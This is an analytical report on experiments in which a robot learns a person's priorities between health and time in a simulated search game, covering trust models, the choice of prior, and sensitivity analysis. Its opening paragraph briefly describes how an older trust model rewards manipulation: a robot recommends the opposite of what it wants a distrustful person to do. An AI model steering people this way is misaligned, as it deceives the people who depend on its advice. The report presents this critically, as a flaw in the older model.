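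The 2022 study used a different model, in which a person who doesn't follow a recommendation always does the opposite. At a given level of trust, the probability of each choice is the same for every health weight, so a robot with that model couldn't learn the weights from choices. The older model also rewards manipulation, because a robot that wants a distrustful person to go in without protection would do best to recommend protection. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier simulations where this happened unless the designers added a reward for gaining trust. It reports that the new model removes the problem as long as the robot's values match the person's.

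### Three strategies for the robot

At each site the robot picks the recommendation that maximises the expected reward there plus the discounted reward it expects at later sites. Its advice changes the person's trust, and trust changes how likely the person is to follow later advice, so the robot plans for both. To do that it needs weights for two purposes. It needs the person's weights to predict what they will do and whether they will see a recommendation as a success, and it needs weights of its own to decide which outcomes to aim for. The three strategies differ in where these come from:

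- The non-learner has fixed weights and assumes that the person shares them.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates the person's weights and uses them to predict trust and behaviour, but it still aims for the outcomes that its own fixed weights favour.
- The adaptive learner estimates the person's weights and adopts them as its own.

The non-learner can predict that a person's trust will rise when it will fall. Suppose its health weight is fixed at 0.5 and it advises someone with a weight of 0.8 to enter a building without protection, and the building turns out to hold a threat. Under the robot's weights, the injury and the delay from using protection each carry a penalty of 5. A tie counts as a success, so the robot predicts that trust will rise. Under the person's weights, the penalties are 8 for the injury and 2 for the delay, so their trust falls. A non-adaptive learner with a good estimate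 of the person's weight would predict the fall, but could still give the same advice.

### The simulated missions

In their 2024 book chapter, Bhat and colleagues simulate the mission before testing it with real participants. Their simulated people have a rationality coefficient of 1 and trust parameters taken from participants in the 2022 study. Each building holds a threat with probability 0.3 in the low-risk missions and 0.7 in the high-risk ones. The scans are fairly clear, with readings that cluster around 0.1 when a building has no threat and around 0.9 when it has one. The adaptive robot starts with a uniform prior on the health weight and updates this weight to the posterior mean after each choice. The comparison robot keeps a weight of 0.5, the mean of the same prior.

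People with a health weight below 0.5 had high trust in both robots at the end of the mission, with no clear difference between the two. People with a weight above 0.5 lost trust in the fixed robot, and lost more of it when threats were common, but they kept their trust in the adaptive robot at both threat levels.

A weight of 0.5 makes the robot reckless. At that weight, the penalty is 5 for protection and 5 × d for walking in, where d is the probability of a threat. Because the delay is certain and the injury is only possible, walking in looks better unless the threat is certain too. This matches the threshold 1/(1 + d), which reaches its minimum of 0.5 when d = 1. The fixed robot therefore tells everyone to walk into every building, even when the scan reads 0.9.

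That advice never fails for people with a weight below 0.5. They prefer injury to delay, so they are satisfied with having walked in even when there was a threat. People with a higher weight count the advice as a failure whenever they meet a threat. If such a person starts with α and β both at 5, and each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, their expected trust after 40 sites with the fixed robot would be 0.66 if 30% of the buildings held threats and 0.34 if 70% did. If every recommendation succeeded, it would be 0.90.

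The adaptive robot starts with the same mean, which is wrong for careful people, and at first gives the same reckless advice, but it doesn't have to learn much to stop. Protection is better for any weight above 0.53 when the scan reads 0.9, but only for weights above 0.91 when it reads 0.1. Any weight between 0.53 and 0.91 therefore leads the robot to advise protection at a reading of 0.9 and walking in without it at 0.1. The flat prior's mean of 0.50 is just below this range. If the person rejects the advice to walk in at the first site with a reading of 0.9, the posterior mean rises to about 0.75, which is well inside it.

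Bhat and colleagues also found that agreement on values doesn't always produce trust. When the simulated person and the robot are both extremely cautious, the person's trust is generally very low. If both have a health weight of 0.95, for example, protection gives the higher expected reward whenever the probability of a threat is above about 5%. The robot maximises expected reward, so it recommends protection even where the scan reads 0.1. But the person judges the advice by what happened. In a low-risk mission about 28 of the 40 buildings are empty, and in each of those the advice counts as a failure because the person would have saved time by walking in without protection.

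Bhat and colleagues conclude from this that fully matching the robot's values to the person's may not always be best, and they suggest looking for a middle ground. It isn't obvious that this would help the person. Where the scan reads 0.1, someone with a weight of 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.95 from walking in and a loss of 0.5 from using protection. A robot that recommended walking in would look better in nine buildings out of ten, but its advice would be worse by the person's own standards. Explaining why the robot recommended protection seems better than changing the recommendation.

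The simulated people choose according to the same model that the robot uses to interpret their choices. The simulation can therefore test whether the algorithm works when the model is right, but not whether real people behave like the model.

### The experiment with 24 people

In Bhat and Shi's Experiment 2, 24 students at the University of Michigan each completed three missions, one with each strategy, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether one group was more trusting than another. The researchers varied the order of the strategies between participants to limit the effect of practice, and didn't tell participants which strategy they were working with. The algorithm started with a uniform prior. Threats were present at 23 of the 40 sites (57.5%), which is towards the risky end of the simulations.

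The table gives the average for each strategy.

| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire after the mission (0 to 100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Choices that agreed with the robot, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
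| Intention to rely on the robot (7-point scale) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Measured team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Participants trusted the adaptive learner more than either of the other robots. For average trust, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the strategies were equivalent) is below 0.001 against the non-learner and 0.003 against the non-adaptive learner. For agreement, it is below 0.001 in both comparisons. Trust in the two fixed-weight robots also seems to have fallen during the mission, since it was about 0.1 lower after the last site than on average. Trust in the adaptive learner ended at its average level.

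Learning the person's weights without adopting them made almost no difference. The non-adaptive learner beat the non-learner by 0.03 in average trust and by half an agreement, while the standard deviation of trust between participants was about 0.2. Bhat and colleagues had argued in their 2023 paper that the non-adaptive learner would predict trust and behaviour better, so its recommendations should differ somewhat from the non-learner's. If the recommendations did differ, participants hardly reacted.

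In a workload questionnaire after each mission, participants also rated their own performance higher and their frustration lower with the adaptive learner than with either of the other robots. All four differences were statistically significant, but their p-values were between 0.017 and 0.044, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on trust.

### Higher trust without a clear gain in results

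Bhat and Shi's measure of team performance combines the soldier's remaining health with the remaining time:

performance = stated health weight × % of health left + stated time weight × % of time left

Participants set the stated weights with a slider before each mission. Someone who sets the health weight at 0.8 and finishes with 60% of their health and 20% of their time scores 52. The average score rose from 45.9 with the non-learner to 49.1 and then 51.6 with the adaptive learner, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

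According to the book chapter, participants could usually decide well from the scan and the search times alone, so they made very similar choices whichever robot they had. Agreement rose mainly because the adaptive learner changed its recommendations to match those choices. This fits the results, but it makes the rise in trust less impressive, because a robot that learns to recommend what people were going to do anyway will get their agreement without helping them much. The benefit to outcomes should be larger where people can't judge the risk themselves, although they would then reject less advice and the robot would learn more slowly.

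Bhat and Shi describe team performance as maintained, which is a little stronger than the data support. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 14 to 19 points, so an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a real improvement of five points. A University of Michigan press release from March 2024, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, overstates the result in the other direction by claiming that both trust and team performance improve. The experiment supports the claim about performance only for how well participants thought they had done.

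The model may also have missed part of what people wanted, because it assumes their weights stay the same throughout a mission. In the press release, the university notes that people may take more risks when little time is left, and Bhat says the next step is to remove this assumption. In *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025) used an online study to estimate how the weights depend on the state of the mission. In simulation, a robot with these changing weights achieved better trust and team performance than one with constant weights, but the group had not yet tested it with human participants.

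### How much the comparison owes to the weight of 0.5

The flat prior affected all three robots. In the 2023 paper, Bhat and colleagues explain that they also used it to set the fixed weights of the non-adapting robots, because they had no other basis for choosing those weights. The adaptive learner was therefore compared with robots whose weights stayed at 0.5, the prior's mean. The later experiment appears to have used the same arrangement.

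That guess suited the participants badly. Bhat and Shi expected people to care more about the soldier's health than about time, and the simulations had shown that people with these priorities lose trust in a robot with a weight of 0.5. The gap between 0.42 and 0.65 measures only how much better it is to learn than to keep an unsuitable weight. Bhat and Shi's other experiment compares learning with keeping a well-chosen weight.

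The units may have made the fixed weight even worse. Fifteen seconds is 1% of a 25-minute mission. If the soldier starts with 100 points of health, an unprotected encounter removes 5% of it. By the performance formula, a participant who weights health and time equally should then use protection whenever the probability of a threat is above 0.2. A robot with the same weights but the simulation's equal penalties for lost health and lost time would recommend going in without protection even at 0.9. If the robots in the experiment used those penalties, their advice would have been poor even for participants whose stated weight was exactly 0.5.

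A different flat prior could have given the fixed robots a different health weight. The prior uniform over time given up per unit of health, for example, has a mean health weight of 0.76. Fixed robots with that weight would have recommended protection at the dangerous sites and walking in at the safe ones, and the adaptive learner's lead over them would probably have been much smaller.

### One experiment in several publications

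In the 2023 paper, 12 engineering students at the same university completed the same three missions with the same strategies. They also trusted the adaptive learner most and agreed with it most often, but with so few participants, some of the differences were uncertain. Average trust in the adaptive learner was significantly higher than in the non-learner (p = 0.044), but not significantly higher than in the non-adaptive learner. For trust after the last site, the comparison with the non-adaptive learner gave p = 0.057. Bhat and colleagues wrote that this trend might reach significance with more data, which they were collecting.

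The 24 participants of the later experiment may therefore include these 12. The book chapter adds no new participants, since their ages and its table of results are identical to those in Bhat and Shi's Experiment 2, so the three publications are not three independent confirmations. If the 12 students are among the 24, the researchers also enlarged their sample after seeing promising results, which makes a false positive more likely. The differences in trust and agreement among the 24 are so large that the enlarged sample is unlikely to explain them, but the evidence comes from a small number of students at one university playing one game.

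## The same task with a prior built from earlier participants

Bhat and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by suggesting that researchers could set the non-adaptive robots' weights from data about people, rather than from a flat prior, and then compare the three strategies again. Experiment 1 in the paper by Bhat and Shi is a comparison of this kind. Thirty students played the search game with robots that started from an informed prior, and this time the adaptive learner did no better than the others.

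### Making the prior

Bhat and Shi ran their Bayesian IRL algorithm on the recorded choices of the 45 participants in the 2022 study, starting from a uniform prior. They then produced an "average" distribution to represent the general population and used it as the prior in Experiment 1, instead of a uniform one. They don't give a formula for the averaging. The simplest procedure would be to compute a posterior for each of the 45 people and then average the 45 probabilities for each candidate weight.

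The resulting prior leaned towards saving health, as one might expect in a game where the alternative is getting shot.

An average of this kind mixes real differences between people with the algorithm's uncertainty about each of them. Suppose every earlier participant had a health weight of 0.8, and the candidates were again 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose the algorithm became certain of the weight for half of the participants but learned nothing about the other half because they followed the robot's advice. The second half would keep their flat posteriors, which give 0.8 a probability of one third. The average would then give 0.8 a probability of about 0.67, as if a third of the population had a lower weight. The prior would still favor 0.8, but it would be too spread out and its mean would be too close to the middle of the range.

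Bhat and Shi considered the prior accurate because the earlier participants came from the same population and used the same testbed. They don't report checking it against the priorities that the new participants stated on sliders. Protection also took longer in the later study, about 15 seconds compared with about 10 in the 2022 study, according to Bhat and colleagues. If the algorithm counted protection as 10 units of time in both studies, a person whose weight was estimated at 0.8 in the earlier study should have a weight of about 0.73 in the later one, because each unit then represented more seconds.

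The earlier participants could also earn a bonus of up to $10, depending on how quickly they finished and how much health the soldier had left. Their choices may partly reflect how they thought the researchers would calculate the bonus. The researchers had told them to decide from experience and the robot's recommendation, whereas the later screen showed more information so that participants could make their own decisions if they wanted to. These differences would not eliminate a lean towards health, but they are reasons to treat the prior as only roughly right.

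### Experiment 1

Each participant again completed one mission with each strategy. The last column of the table gives the p-value for any difference among the three strategies.

| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
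| Trust questionnaire after the mission (0 to 100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 0.22 |
| Choices that agreed with the robot, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 0.48 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (7-point scale) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 0.03 |
| Workload (higher is worse) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 0.09 |
| Measured team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 0.14 |

Average trust and agreement were almost the same for all three robots. Participants agreed with the non-learner at 36 of the 40 sites, so a better robot could have removed at most four disagreements per mission. Trust after the last site was higher than average trust for all three robots. In Experiment 2, where the robots started from a flat prior, trust after the last site was lower than average trust for both fixed-weight robots.

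Bhat and Shi suggest that an accurate prior leaves the adaptive learner little room to improve. The University of Michigan gives the same explanation in its press release.

### The robot people wanted to rely on less

The only significant difference was that participants said they would rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner, by 0.64 points on the seven-point scale (p = 0.012).

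Bhat and Shi had not expected this. They suggest that participants may have experienced the robot's small adjustments as unpredictability, and they cite teamwork research according to which people need to be able to predict what their teammates will do. In the protection task, for example, a single observed choice raised the informed-prior robot's estimate of the health weight from 0.69 to 0.78. At a door where the scan reads 0.35, the robot recommends protection only if that estimate is above 0.74. So it would recommend walking in before the update and using protection after it, even though the scan reading was the same. A participant who doesn't know that the robot is learning has no obvious explanation for the change.

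But the experiment didn't test this. The researchers could count how often each robot gave different advice for similar scans, and check whether participants who saw more of these reversals wanted to rely on the robot less. They could also measure surprise directly, as a study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) did in simulation, where the researchers had access to the simulated human's model of the robot. In that study, the robot's actions were more surprising when it misjudged its partner's attitude to risk. Adaptation could therefore make a robot more predictable if it corrects a bad assumption, and less predictable if the assumption was already good.

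The result could also be chance. If the table's seven tests were independent and the strategies were equivalent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 30% of the time. The tests aren't independent, since people who trust a robot also tend to want to rely on it, so this figure is only a rough guide. But the adaptive learner also had the lowest score on the trust questionnaire, the lowest team performance and the highest workload. None of these differences is significant by itself, and the measures overlap, but they make it harder to dismiss the possibility that adapting did some harm.

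If the robot did worse by learning than by keeping its prior, its model was probably wrong somewhere. When the prior and the choice rule are both correct, a robot can't expect to do worse by learning, because it could always ignore what it learned. But it can do worse if it misreads the participant's choices. For example, if a participant takes more risks because time is running out, a robot that assumes constant weights would infer that the person had never cared much about health, and would move away from a correct prior.

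### What changed between the experiments

The results of the two experiments differ mostly for the robots that didn't adapt. Average trust in the non-learner was 0.42 in Experiment 2 and 0.73 in Experiment 1, and agreement with it was 28.2 and 36.0. The adaptive learner did only slightly worse with the flat prior. Average trust in it was 0.65 in Experiment 2 and 0.72 in Experiment 1, agreement with it was 35.6 and 36.0, and the intention to rely on it was 3.58 and 3.70.

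The means and standard deviations support this reading, although they come from two separate groups. The difference in average trust between the experiments is 0.07 for the adaptive learner (95% interval roughly −0.03 to 0.17) and 0.31 for the non-learner (roughly 0.21 to 0.41).

The non-learner never runs the IRL algorithm, so a prior can affect it only by setting its fixed weights, as the flat prior did in the 2023 paper by Bhat and colleagues. Bhat and Shi don't give the fixed weights in Experiment 1. They most likely came from the informed prior, probably from its mean, but this is an inference. It fits the comparison proposed in the 2023 paper and Bhat and Shi's remark that adapting may add little when the robot's reward function is already close to the person's. It also fits the results, because if the fixed health weight had been 0.5 in both experiments, the two groups would have worked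 with the same non-learner, and it would be hard to explain why one group of Michigan students trusted it so much more than the other.

On this reading, the informed prior gave the fixed robots a better weight for all 40 sites, which matters because a fixed robot that starts with a bad weight keeps it for the whole mission. The prior also gave the adaptive learner a better starting point, but the learner could mostly have done without it because it can correct a bad weight after a few informative choices.

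The two experiments allow a rough comparison between learning about the individual and knowing about the group. Replacing the flat prior's weight with a well-chosen one raised the non-learner's average trust from 0.42 to 0.73. Keeping the flat prior but letting the robot adapt raised it to 0.65, about three quarters of that gain. For agreement, adaptation achieved about 95% of the gain. In this task, a designer could therefore have skipped the learning if they had good data about the users, or relied on it with little loss if they had none.

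The Theory of Mind study found that a wrong fixed assumption did similar harm. It paired people with a robot that assumed either the right or the wrong attitude to risk in its partner, for example by treating a cautious person as risk-seeking. When the assumption was wrong, teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, in simulation and with real people. The Michigan group found no significant effect on team performance in either of its experiments.

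### Does alignment help only without a good prior?

Bhat and Shi conclude that personalised value alignment is beneficial only when a good prior is unavailable. If the fixed weights did come from the informed prior, all three robots in Experiment 1 were roughly aligned with the participants from the start. The experiment then tests whether adjusting to the individual helps once the robot is aligned with the group. It provides little evidence about whether alignment itself matters, but the fall in trust from 0.73 to 0.42 suggests that it matters a great deal.

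A non-significant result also doesn't show that two strategies are equal. The published means and test statistics allow a rough estimate of how large a difference Experiment 1 could have missed. The table shows the adaptive learner's score minus the non-learner's, with intervals that were estimated from those statistics and don't appear in the paper.

| Measure | Experiment 1 | Approximate 95% interval | Experiment 2 |
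|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | −5.9 | −12.7 to 0.8 | +26.1 |
| Agreements, out of 40 | 0.0 | −1.4 to 1.4 | +7.5 |
| Measured team performance | −5.6 | −11.5 to 0.2 | +5.7 |

The trust and agreement data support part of the conclusion quite strongly, because the benefit of adapting in Experiment 1 was at most a small fraction of the benefit in Experiment 2. The performance data are consistent with anything from no difference to a loss of about 11 points, so they don't show that adapting is harmless when the prior is good.

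The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each one. Every participant encountered all three strategies, but 30 encountered only robots with the informed prior and the other 24 only robots with the flat one. Bhat and Shi don't report assigning people to the two priors at random. The groups were similar in age (an average of 22.6 and 21.4 years), and about half of each group were women, but they could have differed in other ways.

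The performance scores are a reason to take this seriously. Averaged over the three strategies, team performance was about 59 in Experiment 1 and 49 in Experiment 2. The better fixed weights may have led people to play better, but Bhat and colleagues argue in their book chapter that participants in Experiment 2 made very similar choices whichever robot they had, which makes a large effect of the robot's advice less likely. The scores also depend on the weights that participants stated before each mission, so two groups that played identically could have different scores. For example, someone who finishes with 80% of their health and 20% of their time scores 68 if their stated health weight is 0.8, but only 56 if it is 0.6.

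Trust in the non-learner fell by about one and a half times the standard deviation among participants, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the whole fall. A cleaner experiment would assign people to priors at random. It would also vary the fixed robots' weight separately from the adaptive learner's prior, since the two seem to have changed together.

Bhat and Shi caution that their participants were fairly homogeneous, which made an accurate prior easier to obtain, and they expect this to be harder with people from more varied backgrounds. They also note that most people in this scenario care more about health than time. They suggest that adapting to the individual might help even with an informed prior if the objectives were more evenly balanced. Another application they mention is a rehabilitation robot that has to weigh a patient's tolerance for pain against long-term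 recovery. Patients could easily disagree about that tradeoff, and an average over all of them might suit very few.

### The value of learning

Whether a good prior leaves anything for learning to gain is a question that a calculation can answer, at least in a simple task. The value of learning is the expected reward if the robot knew each person's weights, minus the expected reward if it had to give everyone the advice that is best under the prior:

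value of learning = average over the prior of (the best expected reward for each w) − (the best expected reward of a single action under the prior)

This is an upper limit because it assumes the robot knows the weights perfectly from the start. It also assumes the person follows the advice, so the gain is smaller if they would have ignored bad advice.

In the protection task with d = 0.7, the best expected rewards for people with health weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 are −2.1, −3.5 and −2, which average −2.53 under the flat prior. A robot that has only the prior does best by telling everyone to walk in, which gives an average of −3.73. The value of learning is the difference, 1.2.

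A quicker calculation gives the same number. The advice to walk in is wrong only for people with a weight of 0.8, who each lose 3.6 by following it. They make up a third of the population, so the average loss is 1.2.

With the informed prior, which gives the three weights probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the robot recommends protection. This is the wrong advice for people with a weight of 0.3, who lose 4.9, and for people with a weight of 0.5, who lose 1.5. The value of learning is therefore 0.1 × 4.9 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.79. Although the prior is correct about the population and gives 70% of people the right advice, learning each person's weight would still reduce the average cost per door by about a quarter, from 3.10 to 2.31. The value falls to 0.22 only when the prior is more concentrated, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90.

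The table adds a prior for a divided population, in which half the people have a weight of 0.3 and the other half 0.8. It also shows the value at a fairly safe door and at a very dangerous one.

| Probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | Value of learning, d = 0.1 | Value of learning, d = 0.7 | Value of learning, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Informed: 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
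| Concentrated: 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Divided: 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0 | 1.80 | 2.15 |

The last prior exactly matches a divided population, and learning is worth more under it than under the flat prior. An accurate prior removes the benefit of learning only if the people it covers want nearly the same action or lose little when they get the wrong one. Their values can still differ. For example, if everyone's health weight were between 0.65 and 0.95, they would disagree a lot about how much delay an injury is worth, but all of them should use protection at d = 0.7, so the value of learning would be zero.

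At d = 0.1, it is zero under all four priors, because even someone with a weight of 0.8 should walk in. This may help explain Experiment 1. At the scan readings typical of the group's simulations, 0.1 and 0.9, every weight between 0.53 and 0.91 leads to the same advice. If the scans and costs in the experiment were similar, a robot with any fixed weight in that range would have given nearly all health-minded participants the advice they wanted, and learning their exact weights would rarely have changed that advice. The group seems to have encountered this problem later, because when Bhat and colleagues compared constant with changing weights in their 2025 simulation, they chose the risk levels so that the two strategies would behave differently.

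Learning can also benefit only a minority of participants, which a comparison of average trust could easily miss. Under the informed prior at d = 0.7, the people with a weight of 0.3 are a tenth of the population but receive about 62% of the value of learning, while the 70% with a weight of 0.8 receive none. In a group of 30 people with these proportions, only nine would gain anything, and six of those would gain fairly little. The researchers could use their existing data to check whether participants whose stated weights were far from the prior's mean trusted the adaptive learner more than the fixed robots.

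A designer who uses the value of learning to decide whether a robot should learn at all has to trust the prior used to calculate it. Under the mistaken prior, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the robot recommends walking in at d = 0.7 and the value of learning is only 0.36. If the real proportions are those of the informed prior, seven people in ten lose 3.6 by following that advice, and the true gain from knowing their weights is 2.52 per door.

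## How many observations it takes to outweigh the prior

In the last calculation, the mistaken prior made learning look hardly worthwhile, so a designer can't use the prior to decide how much the prior matters. A better test is a sensitivity analysis, in which the designer repeats the inference from several priors and checks how much evidence it takes before they lead to the same answer. The numbers below, except those credited to named studies, were calculated for this report using the costs and choice rule from the simulation by Bhat and colleagues.

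### Adding up the evidence

To compare two candidate weights, we can write Bayes' rule for each and divide one by the other. The denominator is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the choice is under one weight than under the other. Each further choice multiplies the odds by another ratio. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

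posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios of the observed choices

The prior enters this sum once, however long the robot watches, while every informative choice adds another term.

In the one-building example, with a threat probability of 0.7 and a rationality coefficient of 1, the mistaken prior favoured a weight of 0.3 over 0.8 by seven to one. An unaided use of protection had a likelihood ratio of about 132 in favour of 0.8. Adding the logarithms, −1.95 and 4.88, gives log-odds of 2.93 after one such choice, or nearly 19 to one in favour of 0.8.

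The table adds choices made after advice, using the trust-dependent likelihood from the search task and holding trust constant.

| What the person does | Likelihood ratio, 0.8 to 0.3 | Observations needed to overcome odds of 7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses protection, choosing alone | 132 | 1 |
| Uses protection after advice to walk in | 132 | 1 |
| Follows advice to use protection, trust 0.4 | 2.43 | 3 |
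| Follows advice to use protection, trust 0.7 | 1.41 | 6 |
| Follows advice to use protection, trust 0.9 | 1.11 | 20 |

Trust cancels out of the likelihood ratio when the person rejects advice, so the first two rows are the same. When the person accepts advice, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the trust level, because the probability of accepting is between the trust level and 1 under any weight. At a trust level of 0.7, the limit is 1.43 no matter how different the two weights are or how rational the person is, so a trusting person's agreement is weak evidence of their values.

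The robot's advice, and so partly its prior, determines which of these observations it gets. A robot that uses its estimate of the person's weights as its own and starts from the mistaken prior recommends walking in at this door. At a trust of 0.7, a person with a weight of 0.8 rejects that advice 29% of the time. Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 by 1.41, but one rejection outweighs the prior and eight earlier acceptances together. The six acceptances in the table would instead come from a robot whose own fixed weights favour protection, such as the non-adaptive learner with a high health weight.

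The expected evidence from one door is the log likelihood ratio averaged over the choices a person with a weight of 0.8 might make. It is 4.65 if they choose alone, 1.18 if the robot wrongly advises walking in, and 0.31 if it correctly advises protection. The robot learns almost four times as much after giving bad advice as after giving good advice, but that doesn't justify giving bad advice. It would learn more by letting the person choose alone at the first door or two. The person would lose the robot's help at those doors, but that help may not be worth much if the prior is unreliable.

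### When the three priors agree

The full analysis uses three candidate weights (0.3, 0.5 and 0.8) and the flat, informed and mistaken priors from the one-building example. Each row of the table gives the mean weight after a person has used protection at every door so far, either alone or on the robot's advice when trust is 0.7.

| Evidence | Flat | Informed | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
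| 1 unaided choice | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 2 unaided choices | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 6 acceptances | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 10 acceptances | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 16 acceptances | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Two unaided choices bring the three estimates as close together as sixteen acceptances do. The recommendations agree sooner than the estimates because the robot only needs a mean above 0.59 to recommend protection at this door. One unaided choice is enough under every prior. With acceptances alone, the robot needs two under the flat prior and seven under the mistaken prior. Seven is one more than the six in the previous table because reaching even odds between 0.8 and 0.3 doesn't bring the mean above 0.59.

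Sixteen acceptances are 40% of a 40-site mission. The true number needed would probably be higher, because if the advice keeps succeeding, trust rises and each acceptance becomes weaker evidence.

### Noisy choices, similar doors and changing preferences

A lower rationality coefficient makes each choice less informative and contradictory choices more common. For an unaided person with a weight of 0.8, the average evidence per door against a weight of 0.3 falls from 4.65 at a coefficient of 1 to 0.35 at 0.2 and 0.09 at 0.1. Overcoming odds of seven to one takes about six doors at a coefficient of 0.2 and 22 at 0.1. Once choices are this noisy, halving the coefficient roughly quadruples the number of observations the robot needs.

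The prior's influence also lasts longer when the doors resemble each other. To tell a weight of 0.8 from one of 0.65, the robot needs doors where people with these weights would behave differently. If the coefficient is 1, the prior odds are seven to one against 0.8, and an unaided person's weight is 0.8, the robot needs on average about four doors with a scan reading of 0.4 to outweigh the prior. It needs about 11 doors with a reading of 0.1 or 28 with a reading of 0.9, because people with either weight usually walk in at the safe doors and use protection at the dangerous ones. The scans in the simulation by Bhat and colleagues cluster around 0.1 and 0.9, so a robot there would separate such people slowly. More readings near 0.1 and 0.9 would help a little, whereas some other weights can't be separated by any data. A few doors with intermediate readings would help much more.

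If the person's preference changes, the robot's earlier evidence acts like a mistaken prior. Suppose the robot starts with even odds between weights of 0.8 and 0.3, then watches the person use protection at five doors, alone each time. The person's weight then drops to 0.3 because they are short of time. Each door they now enter without protection is 37 times as likely under 0.3 as under 0.8, but the robot must see seven of these entries before the odds return to even.

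A designer can make the robot forget by shrinking the accumulated evidence before adding each new term, but the original prior then never fades. If the robot discards a fifth of its accumulated evidence at every door, acceptances at a trust of 0.7 can never add up to more than 0.3455 / 0.2, or about 1.73. Offsetting prior odds of seven to one takes 1.95, so this robot would never reach even odds, even with a person who used protection every time it advised them to. Forgetting is still sensible when preferences change, but it makes a good prior more important.

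### How the prior can affect the likelihood

In the search task, the prior can affect how the robot interprets the evidence, although the log-odds rule seems to keep the two separate. This is because the likelihood depends on trust, and the robot judges its own successes using its current estimate of the person's weights. Bhat and Shi describe both learning strategies as using the learned weights in this way. A prior can therefore change the estimated weight, which changes what counts as a success, which changes the estimated trust and finally how the robot interprets the person's next choice.

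Suppose a robot with the mistaken prior tells a careful person to walk into four buildings, and the person obeys each time and finds a threat in every one. The robot's estimate of the person's health weight stays below 0.5, so it records four successes, but the person's actual weight is 0.8, so they experience four failures. If α and β both start at 5, and each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, the robot predicts a trust of 0.64 while the person's expected trust is 0.36.

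The error makes the robot underestimate the evidence from acceptances. If the person accepts advice to use protection at the next door, the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.8 is 2.7 at their real trust, but the robot calculates 1.5. The robot also underestimates the evidence when the person obeys bad advice, which happens to limit how far that evidence misleads it. The error doesn't affect rejections because trust cancels out of their likelihood ratio.

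The participants' trust ratings limit how far this can go, because the robot fits its trust model to them, and falling ratings would contradict a run of supposed successes. A robot without such ratings would have less to correct it. The ratings also contain evidence about the weights that the algorithm doesn't use, since its Bayesian update for the weights uses only the person's choices. For example, if someone's trust falls after the robot sent them into a building with a threat, the trust model implies that their health weight is above 0.5.

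In a sensitivity analysis, the designer should rerun the whole model, including the trust estimates, from each prior, because reusing one set of likelihoods would hide part of the prior's influence.

### Checking a prior when there are too many weights for a table

With one unknown weight, a computer can rerun the inference from a dozen priors almost instantly, but larger models make this slow. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a faster test, which raises either the prior or the likelihood to a power slightly above 1 to strengthen it or slightly below 1 to weaken it. The test reweights samples from the original posterior, so it usually avoids fitting the model again.

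Power-scaling the prior multiplies the first term of the log-odds sum by the power, and power-scaling the likelihood multiplies all the other terms by it. The table shows the probability that the weight is 0.8 rather than 0.3 when the prior odds are seven to one against 0.8. It uses a power of 2 to make the effect easy to see, though Kallioinen and colleagues would use a smaller one.

| Evidence | Original model | Prior squared | Likelihood squared |
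|---|---|---|---|
| One unaided use of protection | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| One acceptance of protection, trust 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

After the unaided choice, strengthening the prior and strengthening the likelihood both shift the posterior noticeably, but in opposite directions. Kallioinen and colleagues interpret this pattern as a conflict between prior and data. After the acceptance, strengthening the prior shifts the posterior much more than strengthening the likelihood does, which they interpret as a sign that the data are weak.

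One measure of prior sensitivity is how far the posterior moves when the prior is raised to different powers, with 0.05 or more as a suggested warning level. For a standard normal distribution, 0.05 corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations when the power doubles. In a model that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, with the same apparently mild prior on every coefficient, the wrist coefficient had a sensitivity of 0.12. Wrist circumference varies far less between people than abdomen circumference, so the same prior was much stronger for the wrist. Adjusting the priors to the scale of the data changed the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86. A robot designer could make the same mistake by giving every reward weight the same prior when the features have very different ranges.

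In another of their examples, a researcher expects a rare event about once in 1,000 cases and observes none in 100. All the observations are of the same kind, so the estimated rate still depends heavily on the prior. Similarly, a robot that has only seen someone use protection can rule out low health weights, but its estimate of how high the weight is still depends largely on the prior.

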